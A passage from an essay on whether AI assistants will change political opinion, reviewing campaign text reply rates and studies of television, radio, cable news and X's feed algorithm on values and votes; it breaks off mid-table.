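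Other campaigns had similar results. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that an assistant supporting Chris Taylor in a 2026 state court race texted more than 1.1 million voters and got just over 10,000 responses, or about 1%. In *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), one vendor told NPR that 5 to 10% of people reply, but its 2.5 million texts had led to only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Few people seem to want to talk politics with a machine unless they have sought it out. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, cites a case in which 73 of 8,000 people were willing to have such a conversation.

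The reply rates are better evidence than the election result. Running an ad with AI-generated pictures tests whether cheaper production helps, not whether a model can argue well. Voters may also have punished the use of AI itself. Ken Paxton, a Republican in Texas, ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivered real remarks that had been partly altered. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Axios, for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), that the left and right both distrust AI, and that Paxton might have done better with the plain quotations.

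The polling argument is even weaker. If an ad changed minds before the final polls, those polls would already reflect its effect, and polls can miss by four points for many other reasons. Republicans might also have lost by more without the ads.

Tadepalli's other main example is foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But these are only the operations that OpenAI caught, and better ones may be harder to catch. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the related point that reported cases of AI influence do not show how effective that influence is.

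### What failed campaigns leave open

Campaign texts reach people who did not ask for them, so campaigns must first get their attention. Someone who opens an assistant is already paying attention, but their existing views are still hard to change. Tadepalli's evidence concerns messages that political actors send to the public, so it does not cover conversations that people start with an assistant.

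Voters do consult assistants about politics. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 political questions to chatbots every week, more than twenty times the number of conversations that the vendor's 2.5 million texts produced. The estimate comes from an AI-marketing company working for a public relations firm, and both benefit if campaigns worry about chatbots. But WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) also reports that voters now ask candidates whether something ChatGPT said about them is true, and that some campaigns pay to monitor chatbots' answers.

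Still, 650,000 questions a week is not many for tools that hundreds of millions of people use. If assistants influence opinion only when someone asks about politics, the little-change view could be right simply because people rarely ask. The effect could be larger if answers to everyday requests also influence political opinion. In the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, persuasion psychologist Jacob Teeny gives the example of someone who asks about dinner and learns that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. One such remark would hardly change a vote, and nobody knows whether thousands of them would have a larger effect.

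People may also be less guarded with an assistant than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments that used a language model to try to change people's minds about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and were persuaded more than those who believed they were talking to a human. Many people thought there was little point in arguing with an AI because its position was fixed. The result counts against Simon's expectation that people will discount what models tell them, though people may well defend a view on abortion more stubbornly than one on when to exercise.

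Election results are also a poor measure of convergence, because opinions can become more alike without changing any votes. Suppose opinion is measured on a scale with a midpoint of 50, and everyone above 50 votes for one party and everyone below 50 for the other. If an assistant at 50 pulls everyone 5% of the way toward it, the standard deviation of opinion falls from 20 to 19. Nobody crosses the midpoint, so every vote stays the same and there is no swing for pollsters to miss.

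The midterms therefore give much stronger support to the view that campaigning hardly moves opinion than to the same view about assistants. The view about assistants rests mainly on general reasons to expect small effects: people seldom ask assistants about politics, they hear from many other sources, and they may return to their old opinions.

### Where the views part

The three views make different predictions mainly because they answer four questions differently.

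| Question | Opinion converges | Opinion divides | Little changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do media change people's values? | Yes | Yes | Rarely, or only slightly |
| Do shared media make societies more alike? | Yes | Only if people keep sharing them | Not noticeably |
| Do assistants give everyone similar answers? | Yes | No, answers vary by user, party or country | It matters little either way |
| Does the influence last? | Yes | Yes | No, it fades or other messages offset it |

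The direction of any change in opinion depends largely on whether assistants give similar answers, which researchers can check now by asking the same questions in different accounts, languages and countries. The size of the change depends on whether media can alter people's values and whether those changes last, which takes years to observe. Television and radio reached most places decades ago, so their effects have had time to appear or fade.

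## What television and radio did to social values

When a new channel or programme reaches some places before others, researchers can check whether people's values change where it arrives. Four natural experiments, in India, Brazil, Tanzania and the United States, suggest that values sometimes change. But behaviour and political interest changed more consistently than moral attitudes, and other researchers have challenged the best-known result.

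### Cable television in Indian villages

Robert Jensen and Emily Oster studied the arrival of cable television in rural India in *The Power of TV*, a 2007 working paper, and published a rather different version under the same title in 2009. They used a 2001–2003 survey of 2,700 households in 180 villages. Cable reached 21 villages during those years, while 91 already had it and 68 still lacked it at the end. Jensen and Oster used a difference-in-differences method, comparing how women's answers changed in villages that gained cable with how they changed in the others.

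Interviewers asked women whether a husband may beat his wife in each of six situations, such as when she neglects the children or cooks badly. Cable lowered the average number of situations women accepted by 0.16, equivalent to about one woman in six accepting one fewer. The share of women with a say in major household purchases rose by 8 percentage points, and the share with money of their own by about 3. Fewer women wanted their next child to be a boy, and fewer became pregnant, mainly because they waited longer between births. Some of these effects were as large as the difference associated with about five more years of schooling, and they moved village attitudes much closer to those in cities.

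Jensen and Oster's explanation is that cable showed villagers how people live in cities. In popular soap operas, women often had jobs, handled money and had small families. But the survey recorded only whether women watched television, not which programmes they saw, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reran the analysis with the original data and code. They got mostly the same numbers but drew a much less hopeful conclusion. Among women with some schooling, the number of situations in which they found beating acceptable fell by 0.32. Among women with no schooling, who made up 54% of the sample, it fell by only 0.06, and their autonomy hardly rose.

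Jensen and Oster also described one of the six questions incorrectly. They wrote that it asked whether a man may beat his wife if her family does not give the expected jewellery or money. Interviewers actually asked whether he may beat her if she misuses household money or spends it on herself, because a suspected dowry murder in Tamil Nadu was in the news at the time. About 80% of women in Tamil Nadu said yes to this question, whereas 3% had said yes to the original one in a national survey. Without this question, the effect on attitudes to beating shrinks by a third and is only marginally significant.

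Iversen and Palmer-Jones also tried a stricter measure, which counts only women who reject beating in every situation, and found no effect. That measure may be too strict, since it misses a woman who used to accept beating in five situations and now accepts it in four. Their other doubts are harder to dismiss. The effects appeared in the same year as cable, which is fast for views about marriage, so something else that reached the villages around the same time might have caused them. And only 21 villages gained cable, so a chance difference can easily look like an effect.

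The weakest claim is that cable television kept girls in school. In separate records from Tamil Nadu, enrolment seemed to rise with each year of cable access. Most of that link disappeared when Iversen and Palmer-Jones restored to the data villages that had reported no enrolment in some years, then accounted for the quality of school buildings and for teaching in English.

Jensen and Oster replied to an earlier version of the critique, *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India* (2014). They pointed out that the effect lost statistical significance in only one of 18 ways of constructing the index of attitudes to beating. Berk Özler, a World Bank economist, quoted the reply and sided with them in Development Impact's *How scientific are scientific replications?*. He called the removal of the disputed question data mining, and objected that the critics had run 54 tests for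 differences between groups without allowing for some to look significant by chance.

The finding about schooling is stronger than Özler's criticism might suggest. The 2018 version reports only three comparisons by schooling, and the differences for acceptance of beating and for autonomy are each about 2.7 times their standard error. Both remain significant after correcting for three tests, though not for 54. Jensen and Oster had also reported larger effects among better-educated women in 2007. So cable probably changed some views, but mainly among women who had been to school. If those women already accepted beating less often than their neighbours, as seems likely, cable brought views in villages closer to those in cities while widening disagreement within the villages.

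### Soap operas and births in Brazil

Brazilian women had about six children each in 1960 and little more than two in 2000, although the government ran no campaign for smaller families. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea investigated whether novelas, the Globo network's evening soap operas, had contributed to the decline. In 115 novelas that Globo broadcast between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21% had only one.

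Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years. La Ferrara and her colleagues matched those dates to census records on women aged 15 to 44 and found that the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about half a percentage point, or 5%. An extra 1.6 years of schooling had roughly the same effect. Births fell most among poorer women and among women in the middle and later childbearing years, so novelas seem to have led women to stop having children at a younger age rather than to start later. An effect of 5% is far too small to account for most of the decline in Brazil's birth rate.

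Globo did not expand at random. If it went first to richer and more urban places, families there might have been shrinking anyway. La Ferrara and her colleagues found no drop in births in the year before the signal arrived, which makes that explanation less likely. Their more unusual evidence comes from the novelas themselves.

Parents named their babies after the characters. In places with Globo, the 20 most popular names for newborns had about a one-in-three chance of including the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with less than one in ten in places without it. This shows that people were watching and that the characters mattered to them, but not that they wanted families like the characters had.

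The timing of plots comes closer to showing that the content of novelas affected births. Births fell more in the years just after novelas in which characters rose in society, and the effect was stronger among women close in age to the leading female character. Rising incomes or new electricity lines might explain why births fell in places with Globo, but not why the decline varied with the plots. The arrival of SBT, a rival network that relied heavily on imported programmes, had no such effect, so merely having something to watch in the evening does not seem to explain the decline.

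The study measures behaviour. A couple might have stopped at three children because they had come to think small families were better, or because a novela had made them want a richer life, which they could not afford with a fourth child. In the second case, their moral views about family need not have changed.

### A stronger radio transmitter in Tanzania

Researchers find most natural experiments afterwards and then choose which outcomes to report. Green, Groves and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *The Effects of Independent Local Radio on Tanzanian Public Opinion* by planning their study in advance. Pangani FM, a station run by a Tanzanian development organization, was about to get a more powerful transmitter from UNESCO. The station switched it on briefly so the researchers could map the new signal's reach. They detected a strong signal in 18 villages in the Usambara Mountains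 that previously could not receive the station and no signal in 74 others, then matched villages with the signal to similar ones without it.

The researchers interviewed villagers in March 2018, four weeks before the transmitter began regular service, and again in late 2020. They had registered their hypotheses beforehand. Of 60 characteristics measured in the first survey, four differed significantly between the two sets of villages, about as many as random assignment would produce by chance. The main analysis covers 790 people who owned radios.

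Pangani FM devoted much of its airtime to violence by husbands, forced and early marriage, and violence against children, covering them in dramas and phone-in shows as well as the news. The share of people who named the station among their main ones was 23 percentage points higher where its signal had arrived, and people's earlier views on gender hardly predicted whether they listened.

Political interest rose by 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, from an already high average of 79. The share who could identify the prime minister rose from 76% to about 84%. But an index of attitudes on gender equality did not change, and the estimate is precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. People were no more likely to reject wife-beating or to think that husbands should share the housework. Attitudes to hitting children hardly changed, and people felt no warmer toward other ethnic groups. The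 one clear exception was that the share who would encourage a daughter or niece to run for office rose by 6.4 percentage points.

These figures are averages for all radio owners in the villages, many of whom never listened. Green and colleagues estimate that the effects on people who listened because the signal had arrived were about four times as large. That would mean a rise of roughly 25 points in willingness to encourage a daughter to run for office. Effects that were near zero on average would also be near zero for these listeners.

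The Tanzanian results are more trustworthy than the Indian ones because the researchers could not pick their outcomes after seeing the data. But they cover only one station in one mountain range over a couple of years, and values might take longer to change. The station campaigned directly for gender equality, yet it changed general attitudes less than commercial cable apparently did in India. Either entertainment persuades better than campaigning, or the Indian estimates are too high.

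### Sesame Street and the voters it raised

*Sesame Street* began in the United States in November 1969, and in the early 1970s more than half of children aged 2 to 5 who could receive it watched in a given week. The show was set in a racially mixed city neighbourhood. Its first characters included Susan, a Black nurse, and her husband Gordon, a Black history teacher. Mississippi's commission for educational television voted in May 1970 to keep the show off the air, then reversed the decision after a public backlash.

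Some children could not watch the show because their local public station broadcast on UHF, a band whose signals travelled less far and which many television sets could not receive. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine had used these differences in coverage to study the show's effects on schooling. Duquennois and Zeng (2024), in *Casting roles, casting votes*, applied the same approach to politics. They compared people born from 1964 to 1968, who were young enough to watch before starting school, with people born from 1959 to 1963, who were already at school when it first aired. They checked whether the difference between the two age groups was larger in counties with better coverage.

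The main data are 57,221 responses to election surveys from 2006 to 2020, when the people studied were in middle age. Those who had been of preschool age in places with coverage 20 percentage points higher were 2.8 points more likely to vote, according to official turnout records. They were also 5.4 points more likely to report voting for a minority candidate for the House of Representatives who faced a white one, and 3.8 points more likely to report voting for a woman who faced a man. Democrats gained because they ran more such candidates. In contests between two white men, the extra votes were split between the parties.

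General political views changed much less. Support for same-sex marriage rose, but people became less favourable to relaxing immigration rules, and views on abortion, the environment and policies about race did not clearly change. Duquennois and Zeng also analysed about 350,000 online tests of how quickly people associate Black and white faces with good and bad words. White test-takers' scores showed only about 0.01 standard deviations less bias for the same 20-point difference in coverage. White people's stated preference between the two groups did not clearly change.

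The effect on votes is hard to reconcile with the small change in bias. In the 28 cities with viewing figures, 20 points more coverage was associated with about 12 points more young children watching in a given week. If the show worked only through those extra viewers, dividing the 5.4-point rise in support for minority candidates by 0.12 implies that watching raised their support by about 45 points, four decades later. That is very hard to believe. Weekly figures miss occasional viewers, and children might have influenced one another, but neither seems likely to explain so large an effect.

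Problems with the data do not explain it either. The surveys record where people lived as adults, and in a smaller survey that followed families over time, fewer than half of this generation still lived in the county where they had grown up. Many people were therefore probably matched to the wrong childhood coverage, which should make the measured effect too small. Better coverage also brought children other programmes from the same public stations, so some of the measured effect may come from them rather than from *Sesame Street*. The direction of the result may well be right, but the true effect on votes is probably much smaller than the estimate.

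### How a programme might change a value

| Medium | What changed | What did not clearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Cable television, India | Women's autonomy, preference for sons, births, acceptance of beating in some situations | Rejection of beating in all situations, views of women without schooling |
| Globo, Brazil | Births, babies' names | Moral views, which the study did not measure |
| Pangani FM, Tanzania | Political interest and knowledge, support for daughters in politics | General views on gender, punishment of children and ethnic groups |
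| *Sesame Street*, United States | Turnout, reported votes for minority and women candidates | Most policy views, white people's stated racial preferences |

Television and radio changed concrete choices more readily than principles. Someone may come to like the idea of a niece in parliament, or vote for a Black candidate, without changing a general belief about gender or race. Role models could work in this way, because a character makes one particular life easier to imagine. The best evidence comes from Brazil, where women responded most to heroines of their own age. But role models do not always have an effect. *Hum Log*, India's first soap opera with a social message, drew up to 90% of the audience in northern India in 1984 and 1985, yet Iversen and Palmer-Jones cite research in which watching it did not make viewers more aware of women's issues.

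New information, by contrast, may do little to change values. Listeners in the Tanzanian villages were more likely to know that a court had struck down religious exemptions to the minimum marriage age, and 19 points more likely to accept protective equipment against Covid-19 from the interviewer. However, their attitudes to gender equality did not change.

A programme can also change what people think their neighbours accept. In Tanzania, people's impressions of local norms about partner violence seem to have shifted, although their own views on wife-beating did not. In India, women in homes without a television also gained some autonomy. They might have watched at a neighbour's house, or the village's expectations might have changed around them. Such changes can also mislead researchers, because a woman who has learned that city people disapprove of wife-beating may give an interviewer the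 answer that sounds modern. Survey answers would then become more alike before convictions did, and convictions might never follow.

Finally, a programme can affect people by replacing something else they would have done or heard. In laboratory experiments, people become more aggressive just after watching violent clips. But Price and Dahl describe a study by Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna in which, for every million people who went to see a violent film, violent crime fell by about 1.2% on the evening of a release and fell further overnight. Some of the people most likely to commit violent crimes were at the cinema instead of in a bar. In Tanzania, Pangani FM seems to have replaced music and government stations, and people who could receive it were 12 points less likely to recognize one of the country's most famous musicians. Some of the rise in their political interest may therefore be due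 to listening less to those other stations.

### Remote villages and people with the internet

People in the Indian and Tanzanian villages had access to less media than most users of AI assistants, but they were not cut off. Even in Indian villages without cable, 93% of women with some schooling and a television at home watched at least once a week. Cable gave Indian viewers more channels, and Pangani FM competed with other stations. Still, a new source probably matters more to someone with few alternatives than to someone with a smartphone. Green and colleagues warn that their results depend on how many competing media people have.

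Evidence from places with plenty of media is thinner. *Sesame Street* reached a country where 95% of households had a television, but its audience was too young to have settled political views. A closer comparison is *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality series about teenage mothers that began in 2009. Births fell more where MTV was already popular, and from this Kearney and Levine estimated that the show lowered teenage births in the United States by about 4%. Critics replied that births in those areas had been falling faster before the show began. Kearney and Levine (2016) defended their result by pointing to many tweets in which viewers wrote that the show made them want to use birth control. The tweets make an effect plausible, but they don't show whether earlier trends explain the result.

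A large shift in a remote village may also reflect how much its people's views initially differed from those on television. If a channel moves everyone the same fraction of the way toward the view it shows, villagers who start far from that view change more than city-dwellers who already nearly share it, and the gap between the two groups narrows. The city-dwellers' smaller shift would be much harder to detect.

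But television in India does not seem to have affected all women equally. Women without schooling were probably the furthest from the urban views on screen, and their views changed the least. Internet users may be more like the women who had been to school, in which case the average effect in the villages could understate how readily internet users respond to something new. But internet users also have far more sources competing for their attention, which should reduce the effect of any one of them. None of the four studies can show which difference matters more.

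## What slanted broadcasting did to votes and political views

Political influence is easier to trace than changes in family values, because official results record how every town voted, even if no researcher ran a survey there. The best evidence comes from rich countries where people already had plenty to watch. Politically slanted television has moved votes there, in most estimates by about one percentage point in the places where it became available. The effect on people who actually watched seems much larger, but estimates of it vary enormously.

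### Fox News, town by town

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996 as a 24-hour cable channel to the right of its main competitors. Cable companies could carry only so many channels and made separate deals with Fox, so neighbouring towns often got it in different years. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had Fox by 2000.

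DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns within the same congressional district or county, adjusting for their populations and cable systems, and found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 points more where Fox was available. In the raw figures, the Republican share rose less in towns with Fox (5.9 points) than in towns without it (7.1 points), but these two groups are poorly matched. The towns with Fox were larger and more urban, and their cable systems carried far more channels.

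DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate changes sign after adjustment, which is a reason to doubt it, but they tested it in several ways. After adjustment, a town's vote in 1996 did not predict whether it would have Fox in 2000. Towns that got Fox had not been moving toward the Republicans any faster than their neighbours in the two previous election cycles. Towns that got Fox only between 2000 and 2003 showed no extra Republican gain in 2000, before it arrived.

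The effect was small, but the election was extremely close. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox moved about 200,000 votes nationally and 10,800 in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes. Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox hardly covered, so Fox seems to have increased viewers' support for the party, not only for Bush. Some of the gain probably came from people who would not otherwise have voted, since turnout rose in Democratic districts.

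The persuasion rate, the share of viewers not already on Fox's side whom it won over, is much harder to estimate. Estimates range from 3% to roughly 28%, depending on who counts as a viewer and which areas are compared. Fox's arrival on local cable raised the share of residents who watched at least one full half hour a week by only 3.7 points when comparing towns within districts, and by 2.5 points within counties. Dividing the vote gains of 0.42 and 0.69 points by those figures gives rates of roughly 11% and 28%. (The corrections for people who already voted Republican and for people who did not vote nearly cancel out here.) If viewers include anyone who recalls watching in the past week, the audience is several times larger and the rate falls to between 3 and 8%.

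Competition from other channels seems to have weakened Fox's effect. For every ten extra channels on a town's cable system, the effect was 0.13 to 0.19 points smaller, perhaps because fewer people there watched Fox.

### Why the later estimates are larger

By 2002 the vast majority of cable subscribers could get Fox, so few towns without it remained for comparison. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) instead compared towns by Fox's channel number, which depended largely on which slots were free when the cable company added it. Fox gets more viewers as channel 25 than as channel 65, because the most popular channels tend to have low numbers and people looking for something to watch are more likely to stop at a channel near those.

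Lowering Fox's channel number by one standard deviation added about 2.5 minutes a week to the average household's viewing of Fox. In the 2008 election, this extra viewing raised the Republican vote by about 0.3 percentage points. Fox did not have lower channel numbers in places whose populations would be expected to vote Republican. The best check on whether cable companies gave Fox better slots where people already liked it uses satellite subscribers, who live in the same postal areas but see a national channel list. If cable companies had done this, Fox's local cable number would have predicted how much Fox the satellite subscribers watched, but it did not.

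To work out what this implies for whole elections, Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which viewers move toward the position of the channels they watch. For someone who watches a single channel, their estimate works out as:

share of the distance moved in a year = 0.052 × weekly hours ÷ (1 + 0.052 × weekly hours)

Watching a channel for an hour a week over a year moves a viewer about 5% of the way to the channel's position (a pull of about 0.05), and five hours a week moves them about 21%. The data determine how far viewers move, but the model assumes that they move toward the channel, so it does not allow for viewers who dislike what they see and move away.

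In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grows because Fox's audience roughly doubled over those years and its coverage became more conservative, which they measured by comparing the phrases used on air with those used by members of Congress. In the model, viewers who stop watching also do not drift back to their old views, so the channel's influence accumulates.

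The figure for 2000 fits the earlier study, but the one for 2008 is hard to believe. Barack Obama won that year by about 7 points. If 6.34% of voters had switched from his opponent to him, he would have won by about 20, the largest margin since 1972. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu said the later effects were larger than expected. The estimates also rely on extrapolating a long way from differences of a few minutes of viewing a week. In the 2008 data, an extra hour of Fox a week raised the chance of voting Republican by about 7 points, but the plausible range is from almost nothing to 15 points.

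Martin and Yurukoglu also found that nearly 40% of the towns DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox in 2000 actually had it. With better records, DellaVigna and Kaplan's method gives a gain of 0.26 to 0.36 points, roughly half the published figure. Random mistakes of this kind would normally make an effect look smaller than it is, so the drop in the estimate after correction suggests that these mistakes were not random.

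### Did Fox persuade opponents or rally supporters?

A channel can help a party by winning over the party's opponents, which reduces disagreement, or by making the party's supporters more loyal, which increases it. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, watching three more minutes of Fox a week in 2008 made a typical Democrat about 1 point more likely to vote Republican, compared with 0.4 points for a typical Republican. This difference follows partly from the model's assumption that a channel pulls viewers towards its own position, and that people further from that position move more.

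Hopkins and Ladd (2014), in *The Consequences of Broader Media Choice*, found nearly the reverse. Access to Fox had no detectable effect on voting intentions on average. It had a sizable effect among Republicans and independents who leaned toward neither party, but not among Democrats. If that is right, Fox added to political disagreement even though its average effect was close to zero.

Slanted news can also divide people if they choose channels near their own views. Martin and Yurukoglu simulated ten years of cable news for 10,000 viewers who chose this way. Viewers on the right gathered around Fox and viewers on the left around a point between CNN and MSNBC, and a standard index of polarization rose by about 2.5%. This is similar to the rise in American survey data over a decade, which was small and uncertain. When the simulated viewers ignored a channel's politics in choosing what to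 watch, fewer of them ended up with extreme views and the whole population shifted to the right. So a slanted source can bring people closer together if its audience is politically mixed.

### Berlusconi's light entertainment

The Italian case is stranger because the television network involved carried almost no politics. Silvio Berlusconi assembled the network, later called Mediaset, from local stations in the early 1980s. Light entertainment filled 63% of its airtime and films another 27%, while the state broadcaster, RAI, gave more than half of its airtime to news and educational programmes. Mediaset introduced news bulletins only in 1991, and Berlusconi founded his party, Forza Italia, in December 1993.

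*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) compared places that Mediaset reached before 1985 with places it reached later. In 1985 about half the population could receive a good signal, and by 1990 almost everyone could. Like Olken's study in Indonesia, the paper used chance differences in reception caused by terrain, and it compared towns within the same small area. A signal stronger by one standard deviation in 1985 raised Forza Italia's vote share in 1994 by 0.85 percentage points. Signal strength did not predict how towns had voted in the elections from 1976 to 1992, and the effect was about the same in towns with fewer than 10,000 people, which were too small for anyone to have targeted for political reasons.

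The gain lasted through five elections, reaching 1.0 point in 2008, and disappeared in 2013, more than twenty years after the difference in access had ended. By 1990, places reached early had had only about three more years of Mediaset than the others. Assuming each year of exposure had the same effect, Durante and colleagues extrapolate that Forza Italia would have received about 1.5 points less in 1994 without any entertainment television in the 1980s.

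Surveys show that the effect came from two age groups that watched a lot of television. A signal one standard deviation stronger raised support for Forza Italia by 7.8 points among people who had been under 10 in 1985, and by 9.8 points among those who had been 55 or older. It had little effect on people between those ages. Most of the children were still too young to vote in 1994, so they cannot account for the effect in that year's election. But they replaced older voters in later elections, which helps explain why the effect lasted.

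Durante and colleagues offer a different explanation for each group. Older viewers became attached to the network. Those in areas where the signal had been stronger were 17 points more likely to watch its news once it began airing news, which favoured Berlusconi. For them, entertainment may have mattered mainly because it brought them to a channel that later became slanted.

Children exposed to Mediaset seem to have grown up with weaker skills and less interest in public life. In a 2012 test of adults, those who had lived with a stronger signal before the age of 10 scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and about a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy, though the literacy difference falls just short of statistical significance. They were also 15 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and about 10 percentage points less likely to belong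 to a voluntary association. People who were older when Mediaset arrived showed no comparable decline.

In military records covering some 1.36 million conscripts, a stronger signal also lowered test scores, but only by 0.02 to 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The share of men who scored too low to serve rose by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. The army's test drew partly on a personality questionnaire, so it measures ability imperfectly. The large effects in the adult tests come from a much smaller sample and are probably overestimates.

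Lower scores plausibly led to more votes for Berlusconi, since Forza Italia did better in places with less education and fewer associations, and Berlusconi used simpler words than most of his rivals. But Durante and colleagues show only that skills and votes changed in the same generation, not that one change caused the other.

Mediaset may have left viewers with a lasting distrust of ordinary politicians, which could help more than one party, but it does not seem to have made them conservative. Early viewers were 6 percentage points more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote and 4 points more likely to say that immigrants steal jobs, but they were no more opposed to abortion or same-sex couples' rights. In 2013, when the effect on Forza Italia's vote disappeared, the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with quite different policies, won about half a percentage point more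 of the vote in places with early access.

### Sinclair and the split between two kinds of election

Sinclair Broadcast Group, the largest operator of television stations in the United States, requires its local stations to air conservative segments. Before the 2016 election, one segment asked viewers not to vote for Hillary Clinton because the Democrats had supported slavery in the 19th century. Sinclair bought many stations between 2012 and 2017, expanding from 726 counties to about 1,600. In *Something Biased This Way Comes*, Mateen and Romero (2024) compared counties where Sinclair operated with counties it had not yet entered, or where it had tried and failed to buy stations from Tribune Media.

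After Sinclair's arrival, the Republican share of the presidential vote fell by about 1 percentage point in the first election and 2 in the second. But a few elections later, Republicans were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to win the local seat in the House of Representatives.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one measures votes and the other measures seats. House candidates of both parties also lost votes, but Republicans won more seats because Democrats lost more votes. By the third election, voters in a district entirely within Sinclair's reach cast about 40,000 fewer votes for Democrats and 20,000 fewer for Republicans than expected.

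Mateen and Romero attribute this to a change in the candidates. Democratic primaries attracted more liberal contenders, but the nominees were more conservative than before, and liberal voters may have stayed home as a result. Republican nominees also became more conservative at first. Presidential candidates are the same everywhere, so local television cannot affect who runs. If this account is right, a slanted station can shift politics toward its own views without persuading many voters.

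The comparison group gives some reason to doubt the House result. Tribune's counties had about four times as many people on average as those Sinclair entered, and Republicans lost House seats there after 2012 while holding steady in Sinclair's counties. The result could partly reflect cities moving toward the Democrats, although Mateen and Romero adjust for many differences between the counties. But that shift would not explain the Republicans' presidential losses. Mateen and Romero also cite earlier research that linked Sinclair's purchases to lower approval of Obama and worse results for Democrats, so even the direction of the presidential effect is uncertain.

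### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In a randomized trial reported in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited more than 700 regular Fox viewers and offered a random subset $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week during September 2020. They quizzed these viewers about the programmes to check that they had watched.

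By the end of the month, the viewers who switched knew more about what CNN had covered, especially the pandemic, and had changed some opinions. They were 7 points more likely to support voting by mail and 13 points less likely to think that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won. They also became somewhat more critical of Donald Trump and began to suspect that Fox would not report his mistakes. It is surprising that their views changed at all, since most were committed conservatives and the election was only a few weeks away.

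Most of the change had faded two months later. By then the payments had stopped, and participants had largely gone back to their usual viewing. We therefore cannot tell from the trial whether the new views would have faded without further news or whether watching Fox again changed them back.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

Social media feeds can be slanted too, even if nobody edits them. Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment in 2023 with nearly 5,000 active American users of X, formerly Twitter (*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026). They randomly assigned users to either a feed arranged by the platform's algorithm or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed.

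Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, such as immigration and crime. They were also more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Their party identification and their hostility toward the other party did not clearly change.

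Moving from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and it led them to follow conservative activists. Users kept following those activists after switching the algorithm off, so their chronological feeds still contained the activists' posts. This may also explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes. But different users made each switch, so the experiment did not test what happens when someone turns the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again.

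In most of these cases, the influence lasted about as long as the habit that produced it. The Fox viewers who were paid to watch CNN went back to Fox and to most of their old opinions. The influence lasted longer among X users, who kept following their new accounts, and older Italians, who kept watching Mediaset. The Italian children are the main exception, since the difference between them persisted for decades even though everyone their age had the same channels by 1990.

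### Access, viewing and missing null results

The trials show larger changes than most of the rollouts, partly because a rollout's average includes everyone with access, and few people who could get Fox in 2000 watched it. If most people used a medium, its average effect would be much closer to its effect on users, so the small shift from Fox's arrival does not mean a more popular source would also have a small effect.

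Estimates of the effect on viewers depend heavily on who researchers count as a viewer and how they model those viewers. For Fox in 2000, DellaVigna and Kaplan's persuasion rates run from 3 to 28%, while Martin and Yurukoglu's model gives 58%. Martin and Yurukoglu suspect that people who watch a channel because its number is convenient have weaker political loyalties than most, which would make them easier to persuade. Volunteers in a paid trial may also be unusually open to other views.

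Publication bias is another reason to expect the true effects to be smaller. In DellaVigna and Kaplan's comparison within districts, the standard error is about 0.15 points, so an estimate has to be around 0.3 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2, only about one study in four would reach that threshold. If journals published only those studies, every published estimate would overstate the effect by nearly half or more.

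DellaVigna and Kaplan report that an early draft of their paper found no effect. That draft gave every town equal weight regardless of size, included several hundred towns with unreliable data and covered four fewer states. The later choices are easy to defend, since a village should not count as much as a city when estimating the effect on the average voter, but the researchers made them after seeing the first result. Correcting the cable records later halved the estimate. Null results are sometimes published, such as Hopkins and Ladd's finding that Fox had no average effect. But researchers also choose what to study, and a famous channel whose party has just won an election attracts more attention than one that seems to have changed nothing.

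The first three effects below are for places and the last two are for people who took part in a trial, so they cannot be compared directly.

| Medium | Exposure | Duration | Effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News (DellaVigna and Kaplan; Martin and Yurukoglu) | Channel available on local cable by 2000 | Up to four years | Republican presidential vote up 0.4 to 0.7 points, or 0.26 to 0.36 with corrected data | No sign of fading by 2004, while the channel remained available |
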